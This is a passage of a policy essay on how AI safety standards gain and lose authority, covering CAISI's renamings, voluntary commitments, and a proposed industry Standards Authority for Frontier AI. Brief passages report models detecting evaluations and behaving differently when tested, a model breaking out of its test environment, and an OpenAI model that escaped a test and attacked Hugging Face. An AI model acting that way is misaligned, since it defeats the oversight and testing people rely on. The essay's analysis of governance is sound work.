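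This is a good argument for letting several AI security standards compete, but it becomes weaker when the law selects one of them. People were free to use something else if Wi-Fi stopped satisfying them. A harmonised standard has a legal advantage over its rivals, so companies may follow it even if it is worse. The objection to the Clipper Chip then applies to a private standard too. Mueller and Yoo want governments to give strategic support to private standards, but the effect on competition depends on the kind of support. A duty to explain leaves companies free to choose among standards, while a presumption of conformity pushes them towards one.

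The democratic objection, that unelected drafters are making political decisions, is harder to answer. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no limit on how often hiring software may wrongly reject a good applicant, or on how much more often it may do so for one ethnic group than another. If a standard sets those limits, its drafters have decided how much unfairness the public must accept. Voters cannot remove the members of JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, as they could a legislator who chose badly.

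Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards can have a democratic deficit, but argue that a well-designed process gives companies, campaigners and others a structured way to negotiate what a value such as fairness should mean in practice. That may produce a more informed decision than a legislature would reach, but only if the people at risk can take part on roughly equal terms. It would be better for legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and for standards committees to work out how to measure it. The state laws on frontier AI instead let each developer set its own thresholds.

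People may have to buy a standard to learn what the law expects of a company, because ISO and many national standards bodies charge for copies, partly to fund their work. In 2023 an American appeals court decided that a non-profit could post standards online for free after governments had incorporated them into law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four of them, most of which concerned toy safety. Neither ruling made every standard free. NIST's documents are free, and SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, but a reader who finds ISO/IEC 42001 cited in one of those frameworks may still have to pay to read the standard.

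## What makes a standard lose authority?

A voluntary standard's authority usually depends on members, campaigners, buyers and sponsors, who can withdraw their support at any time. Standards written into law are better protected. Colorado's legislators, for example, had to pass a new statute to remove NIST's framework from state law. A standard that loses support often stays in use, but fewer people defer to it.

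### When membership becomes a liability

In April 2021, a group of banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the UN's support. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 banks that together held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

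Nobody could fine a member of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance for missing its targets, so the alliance depended on banks believing that membership was worth the trouble. American banks' view changed after Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Six of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, left within about two months, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust rules. An agreement among competing banks to lend less to oil companies can look like an illegal boycott.

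The remaining members loosened the standard, a strategy Cashore and colleagues call conforming. The alliance had required targets in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and in April 2025 its members voted to let banks aim for "well below" 2°C instead. The American banks did not come back. The looser target did not address the accusation that joining the alliance was itself collusion. HSBC and Barclays, two of Britain's largest banks, left that summer, and each exit left fewer large banks to share the criticism.

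On 27 August, the alliance's steering group called a vote on replacing membership with a published framework, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance. The alliance closed on 3 October. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its work earlier in the year, soon after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

The alliance's guidance remained available after the alliance ended. UNEP FI published a new edition that October, and any bank may still use it. A bank that does so no longer appears on a list of members, which lowers the political risk but makes it harder for outsiders to tell who follows the guidance. AI developers that jointly promised not to release models above a certain level of risk could face the same antitrust accusation, and raising the permitted level would not answer it.

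### When supporters and adopters walk away

Greenpeace International, a founding member of the forest label FSC, gave up its membership in 2018. It complained that FSC's standard worked unevenly, especially in regions with weak governance. Some of its national offices remained members. Greenpeace's 2021 report *Destruction: Certified* extended the criticism to certification schemes in general.

FSC lost moral legitimacy with some of the campaigners who had first created demand for its label, but its commercial adoption hardly suffered. It had about twice as many chain-of-custody certificates at the end of 2025 as when Greenpeace International left. By 2018 many retailers had written FSC into their purchasing rules, other environmental groups still supported it, and no stricter label of similar size was available. A campaign group's exit would probably do more damage to young standards, such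 as those for AI agents, because buyers do not yet routinely ask for them.

The German state of Hesse did more visible damage to FSC's adoption. After a coalition without the Greens took office in January 2024, the state withdrew its forests, more than 340,000 hectares, from FSC certification. FSC's share of German forest fell by almost 4 percentage points that year, to 10.9%. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of the fall to Hesse's decision, which means that a single owner's withdrawal cut FSC's share by roughly a quarter.

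Government decisions also helped FSC's rival. PEFC's share stayed just below 70% for more than a decade, then rose to 79.3% after the federal government made certification a condition of payments to forest owners during the pandemic. Neither change required anyone to reconsider which label protected forests better, so changes in certified area can reflect a few governments' policies more than most owners' opinions of a standard.

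### When a sponsor changes the mandate

A government can change the purpose of an institute it sponsors without consulting the people who rely on it. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published its strategy in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices, and supporting the institutions and communities that work in the field.

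On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, who had succeeded Gina Raimondo as US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute's guidelines had been voluntary, so they had not limited anyone, but the new mandate narrowed the range of risks it covered and gave the centre work that served American industry abroad.

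Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". After the order, the centre changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 | CAISSI, 2026 |
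|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | The science and practice of AI safety | Helping industry test and secure commercial AI | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Risks it stresses | AI safety in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | The same |
| Work abroad | Cooperation among safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of standards | The same |
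| Developers' cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The centre's daily work changed less than the language used to describe it. It stayed inside NIST, and it still writes guidelines and tests developers' models before release. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that wants a more adaptable federal law, said the 2025 change continued the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. Both descriptions fit the documents. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it had renegotiated older agreements to suit the department's new directions.

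The centre's independence and capacity are in more doubt than its formal tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics feared it might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring more attention and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says that earlier assignments "remain relevant" but that none of the centre's six teams is hiring.

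The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why reports on the safety of certain systems no longer appeared. That account is already partly out of date, because NIST lists guidance issued under the centre's newest name on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and on 24 November the centre published a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. However, these documents explain methods and do not replace published findings about particular models.

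None of this shows that developers have stopped relying on the centre. But it has lost a little authority, because anyone who cites its work now has to check which mandate the work was done under.

### Does failure cost a standard its authority?

A standard would presumably lose authority if it did not work. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a good test of this, because researchers could measure its members' pollution.

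The American chemical industry's trade association adopted the programme in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that did little.

*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical manufacturers that belonged to the association with those that did not, from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the US government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also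 more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations.

Members weren't randomly chosen, so the study can't rule out that they would have done even worse without the programme. Still, a programme that worked well should have had some visible effect on these figures. The industry kept Responsible Care. Associations in dozens of countries adopted it, and the American association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. Evidence of failure may have contributed to that change, but it did not end the programme's standing within the industry.

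A standard can also fail because local conditions prevent companies from meeting it. For *Transnational Private Regulation in Practice*, Bartley (2010) did fieldwork on forest and factory certification in Indonesia. Schemes that included campaigners and unions grew little in either industry, even though the country seemed ideal for certification because deforestation and sweatshops there had caused international controversy and both industries depended on exports. Bartley looks for explanations in Indonesia's legal and social setting, relations between buyers and suppliers, and possible differences between labour and environmental politics.

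FSC's rules on land rights can conflict with national law. FSC expects companies to respect communities' customary claims to forest, but the Indonesian state has treated most forest as its own and given companies permission to log it. A company can't resolve that conflict with better paperwork. European shoppers who see an FSC label on Swedish paper are unlikely to hear about the dispute, so the label can keep its authority in Europe even if it fails in Indonesia.

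Some evidence suggests that certification helped where Indonesian companies obtained it. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) compared villages in certified logging areas with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, though it also left more small gaps in the forest and had no clear effect on fires. Comparing similar villages over time rules out many other explanations, but the companies that sought certificates may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. In Mexico, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no detectable effect on deforestation. These results are too mixed for a buyer to conclude that the label works everywhere or fails everywhere.

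A standard seems to lose authority after a failure only when the people who rely on it can see the failure, blame the standard for it and turn to something better. Credit rating agencies kept most of their influence after serious mistakes, partly because regulators and investors had built their own rules around ratings.

#### Why a process standard is hard to discredit

ISO/IEC 42001 could keep its standing in much the same way. Suppose thieves copy a certified company's model weights. The company's auditor can truthfully say that the company had a policy, assessed the risk of theft and reviewed its controls. The standard also requires the company to correct problems, so the company can present the theft as a reason to follow the standard more closely. Buyers may blame the company or the auditor before they blame ISO.

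To find out whether the standard itself was at fault, someone would have to compare thefts at certified and uncertified developers that faced similar attackers. King and Lenox could do this kind of analysis because American law required factories to report their emissions every year. There is no equivalent public record of attempts to steal model weights, and there are too few frontier developers for a reliable statistical comparison.

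Many buyers also have little reason to ask for evidence that a certificate reduces theft. A purchasing officer who required the certificate can defend that decision after a theft, whether or not the certificate made theft less likely. Bromley and Powell (2012), two scholars of organisations, use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where an organisation carries out its procedures faithfully but nobody can show that they achieve their purpose. This differs from fraud because everyone involved may be doing exactly what the standard requires.

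### Did AI companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced the best early measure of AI companies' compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House voluntary commitments by July 2024. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

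The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. That could mean that the forum encourages good conduct, or only that large developers publish more.

The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. They averaged 17% on its three questions, and eleven earned no points.

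These low scores do not prove that the weights were badly protected. A company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop their own models. But the secrecy meant that outsiders could not rely on the promise. The White House had created no way to monitor compliance, and the study could not establish whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

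Nobody formally ended the companies' 2023 commitments, even after Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but they lost attention as other frameworks replaced them. Trump obtained a new voluntary safety pact in September 2026, and in early November the Associated Press found that his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, which could correct the most obvious flaw in the 2023 commitments.

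In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural for such a young field.

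The study's more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Its results therefore measure what companies promise more than what they do.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, although they govern the most capable systems in practice. The comparison rests on one person's judgements, and Rost presents its patterns as hypotheses for other raters to check.

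### How fast do tests go out of date?

Standards that test a model directly avoid much of this vagueness, but their results become outdated sooner. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American centre assessed it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August. The assessment of GLM-5.2 remained accurate, but a company choosing a model in September would have wanted to know about GLM-5.3.

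Writing the tests takes even longer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the centre's November draft until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is 1.5 times as long as the gap between the two Z.ai models, and the centre will still have to revise the draft afterwards.

A standard can lose authority when its test falls behind the models it covers. If the standard requires a test once a year and a developer replaces its model every two months, the test covers the model on sale for at most two months in twelve. Testing every new version would solve that problem at six times the cost. The test can also become too easy. If every leading model passes, buyers can no longer use the result to choose among them. The standards body can make the test harder, but then this year's pass no longer means the same as last year's.

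A test may also become less reliable as models become more capable, even if its text stays the same. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model might then refuse dangerous requests during the test but fulfil them for customers. A test designer who assumed that models behave the same way in both settings would report a pass that is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

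A process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 goes out of date more slowly than a testing standard because it can require a company to keep choosing new tests without naming any. A testing standard could stay credible by requiring each result to show the model's version and an expiry date, as website certificates do. Buyers would have to accept that most results would soon expire.

### Signs of decline

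The clearest warning that a standard is losing authority is that buyers start making their own checks again. A bank that once accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might begin sending certified suppliers its own questions about model theft. The number of certificates could meanwhile keep rising for years, so surveys of purchasing departments would show the change before the official totals did.

Renewals will soon provide evidence of whether a standard is losing authority. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, so companies that obtained theirs in late 2024 must decide in 2027 whether to pay to renew them. If a company lets its certificate lapse and keeps its customers, its competitors will see that the certificate was no longer necessary. One lapse may reflect only a merger or a tight budget, but several among similar companies would be hard to explain that way.

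When members leave a standards body, it matters most if others follow. If the body loosens its rules soon after large members leave and they still don't return, the rules were probably not their main objection. A campaign group that resigns with detailed complaints about audits may have found a problem that buyers will notice later, even if sales of certified products are still growing.

A government body may lose authority less visibly, as posts stay vacant, revisions come late and it stops publishing findings. A change of name is weak evidence of decline, since CAISSI's official tasks barely changed when it was last renamed. Stronger evidence would be developers no longer giving the centre their models before release, or the centre still testing American models but publishing results only for foreign ones.

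## Could an industry body set accepted standards for frontier AI?

The US government's testing centre has a small budget and a mandate that keeps changing, and the developers whose models it tests have been planning their own standards body. They first wanted that body to have federal oversight, but by September 2026 they had decided to go ahead without it.

### From a federal plan to a private one

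Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He called for an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for most of the body, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

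The body would first choose benchmarks and set the scores that made a model "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, showed signs of deception, or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually keeping some secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

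California's SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so it could miss a very capable model trained with less. Benchmarks would identify that model if its developer ran them honestly. Hassabis expects developers to want the title of "Frontier Lab" for its prestige. That may be true while review is voluntary, but if the test were compulsory, a developer would have a reason to score just below the threshold, so the body would need to run the benchmarks itself.

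Developers already had reasons to want a predictable process. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and that OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it by mid-July. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's similar proposal.

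Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single system to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

A White House meeting on 4 August produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies argued in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the framework while working on its own rules.

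The White House also drafted an order to create a regulator with the industry, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

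The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No news of a launch had appeared by early December.

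### What would the Authority do?

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and approve auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, which could be especially useful because many of those promises are too vague to check. For example, a developer that has promised "strong" protection for its model weights might have to limit how many employees can copy them.

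Approving auditors could give the Authority some legal influence without a new law. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, who must follow "generally accepted" standards that do not yet exist. If the Authority published a method and most auditors used it, a court might treat it as generally accepted. That argument would be harder to make if only the three founders had accepted the method.

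The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's centre, which already does some testing. Some members doubted that the centre had the resources to keep up. If both bodies tested the same model and reached different verdicts, the developer would advertise the more favourable one.

Membership was also undecided. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would therefore set the capability threshold for companies that might have had no say in it. Stan notes that the founders had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

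Candidates to lead the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not yet approached some of these people. Well-known leaders from both parties might make the Authority more acceptable in Washington, but choosing them would not settle who had the final say over its rules.

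### The White House accord and Britain's offer

The Authority already has a competitor that includes its three founders. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. If a model breaks out of its test environment during training, for example, the company's monitoring should detect it, and an internal team should check that the monitoring worked and that staff fixed the problem. An outside auditor should assess whether the controls are effective, and an independent committee of the board should hear from both the internal team and the auditor.

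The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the companies' commitment as a route to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

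The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines below after its AI task force met the companies. These deadlines come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
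| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Each company sets its own internal standards. One could require two people to approve every copy of a model's weights while another required only one, and both could pass their audits, so buyers could not use the results to compare them. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and there is no deadline for completing an audit.

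The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which gives Meta and Nvidia a say they may not have in the Authority. The three founders could bring the Authority's drafts to these meetings. If Meta and Nvidia adopted the drafts, that would be much better evidence of authority than the launch, because the heads of both companies had opposed new oversight. But the two companies might also accept a weak draft to help prevent a stricter law.

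Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has offered to help write best practice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and that the results could later inform formal technical standards. AISI has three years of testing experience and sells no models, so people who distrust the companies may take its advice seriously. It still depends on developers to adopt its recommendations.

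AISI also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a test shortly before release. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so a review in the 30 days before its release could have come too late. The accord's controls are also meant to cover training, and a standard for frontier developers would need to cover it too.

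### Who should write the rules?

Supporters of an industry body can argue that it would probably act faster than anyone else. The European committee JTC 21 took more than three years to publish its first AI standard, and Congress has not agreed on a frontier AI law. Developers see new failures first and can afford the engineers and computing power that testing requires. They could update a test within weeks of finding that a model had learned to cheat on it.

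A developer that delays a model for a month of testing may lose customers to rivals, but a common standard could also reduce that loss by making the rivals wait too. This only works if the main competitors take part. The Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would gain from any delay that applied only to American companies.

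Open-model developers worry that the body's founders would write rules that suit closed models. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez agrees AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

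A rule could exclude open models without mentioning them. Suppose the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. The founders would gain from this rule because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors. The rule might still be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since publishing its weights cannot be undone. The Authority would need to involve people who build open models in deciding which risks justified the rule, so that it could tell a safety rule from a barrier to competition.

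Hassabis proposed to give open-source representatives seats on the board and to exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. The founders had not said whether the Authority would keep either provision. Without these provisions, companies in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance would have a strong reason to support a rival standard, as American timber companies did when they disliked FSC's rules.

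Critics who favor legislation object that a private body can bind only the companies that agree to it. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. A developer that refused to join the Authority would still have to meet those standards, and Congress would answer to voters if they were too weak. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

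ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier models on criteria it has not specified, and a new federal regulator could do the same. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. That is a good reason to keep technical decisions away from the president, but it doesn't show that three developers would be more independent. A law could set the minimum level of safety and leave an independent body to work out the tests.

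### How well does the plan answer five hard questions?

Nine days after Hassabis's proposal appeared, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined it for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser. The three thought a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer but identified five problems it would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The later plan for a private Authority makes some of these problems harder to solve.

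#### Independence

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy liken AI companies that fund their own evaluators to borrowers that pay for their own credit ratings. They would separate writing safety specifications from testing and from the shared equipment that testers use. AI companies could pay for the equipment but not for the specifications.

The Authority would do poorly by this standard if its three founders paid for it and approved its rules. Outside directors would help only if the founders could not replace them or cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. A foundation or government grant could pay for the rule-writing, which costs much less than large-scale testing. Developers could pay fixed fees for the tests several years in advance, so none could threaten to withhold money over a bad result.

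#### National security

A body that tests every leading model before release would know which ones could hack a bank or help someone make a weapon. Foreign spies would want its records. If security agencies took control of the body to protect those secrets, the public might learn very little from it. But if the body avoided dangerous subjects, another country might discover a threat first.

The Authority could avoid much of this problem by leaving the most sensitive tests to the government's centre and the national laboratories. It would still collect incident reports, which a thief could use to learn where a developer's defences had failed. It could store these reports separately and publish only the general lessons, as SAFE proposes. If the Authority decides to test models itself, it will need secure facilities and staff with clearances, which a private body cannot grant.

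#### Legitimacy

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies such as Britain, South Korea and the EU to be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body set international standards. They also thought the public would distrust a body that studied only the dangers companies and security agencies feared and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

This is the private plan's weakest point. Removing the American government might make the Authority look less like a tool of US policy, but it would leave three American companies in charge. Two days before the plan became public, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI. The Authority could improve its position by publishing its drafts, answering objections, and giving foreign institutes such as AISI a formal role. It could be useful without writing rules on jobs and inequality, but it should not present a passing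 result on cyberattacks and biological weapons as proof that a model is good for society.

#### Access and talent

Evaluators usually get access to a model only with its developer's permission, under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. Few people have the skills to test frontier models well, and most of them work for companies.

An industry body has its clearest advantage in testing models. The founders control three of the most important sets of models and could promise access in their membership contracts, including access to models they use only internally. They could also pay competitive salaries. But a developer might withdraw access after a bad result, so the contracts would need to set out what testers may see, for how long, and what happens if a developer refuses. None of this would help the Authority examine models from companies that had not joined.

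#### Measurement

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Testers rely on tests that soon go out of date, and they often don't report how uncertain their results are. Hassabis's quarterly updates and secret tests would help keep the tests difficult but would not make the results more certain.

The Authority's workload could also be heavy. If five developers each released a model every two months and the Authority spent 30 days reviewing each model, it would have two or three under review at any time. It might have to choose between shorter reviews and longer delays. Its rules for reporting incidents might be more valuable than its early tests, because records of real failures would show which tests had missed something.

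### What does FINRA have that the Authority would lack?

The founders based their plan on FINRA, but they had not announced anything equivalent to its three main sources of power.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned Authority | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Almost every firm that deals in shares for the public must join | No law requires anyone to join | Requirements in contracts and insurance policies |
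| Supervising regulator | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | No government oversight | State attorneys general, for developers' published promises |
| Power to expel | Expulsion puts most firms out of business | Powers not announced | Officials who hold up models that have not passed |

Large customers could make membership hard to refuse. If US federal agencies bought frontier models only from companies that followed the Authority's standards, most American developers would probably join. Insurers could charge higher premiums to developers that didn't join. But contracts only put pressure on developers that need the customers, so they would have little effect on a company that gave its model away for anyone to download.

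A supervising regulator would be harder to replace. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Congress granted that power to govern the securities business, so extending it to AI safety would probably take a new law. Claims Journal reported that the administration's plan left the SEC's role undecided.

State and federal laws could partly enforce the Authority's standards. New York could fine a developer for breaking a promise in its published framework to follow them. If the developer were publicly traded, the SEC could also take action against it for telling investors that it complied when it did not. But these laws would not let anyone reject a weak standard, as the SEC can do with a proposed FINRA rule.

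The lack of a supervisor also creates a legal risk. Hassabis suggested that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Such an agreement could draw the same antitrust accusation as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did. Developers would be legally safer if Congress authorised these agreements and appointed an agency to approve them.

A developer expelled from the Authority would lose its good standing and perhaps some customers, but it could keep selling its models. The government has more power, since its export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June. If officials informally agreed to leave alone any model that passed the Authority's tests, developers would have a very strong reason to submit their models and fix any problems the testers found.

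That would give the Authority power closer to FINRA's, but without FINRA's safeguards. Three companies could influence whether a competitor reached the market, under an arrangement Congress had not approved. A stockbroker expelled by FINRA knows where to appeal, but a developer subject to both a private test and an unpublished government policy might not know which decision to challenge.
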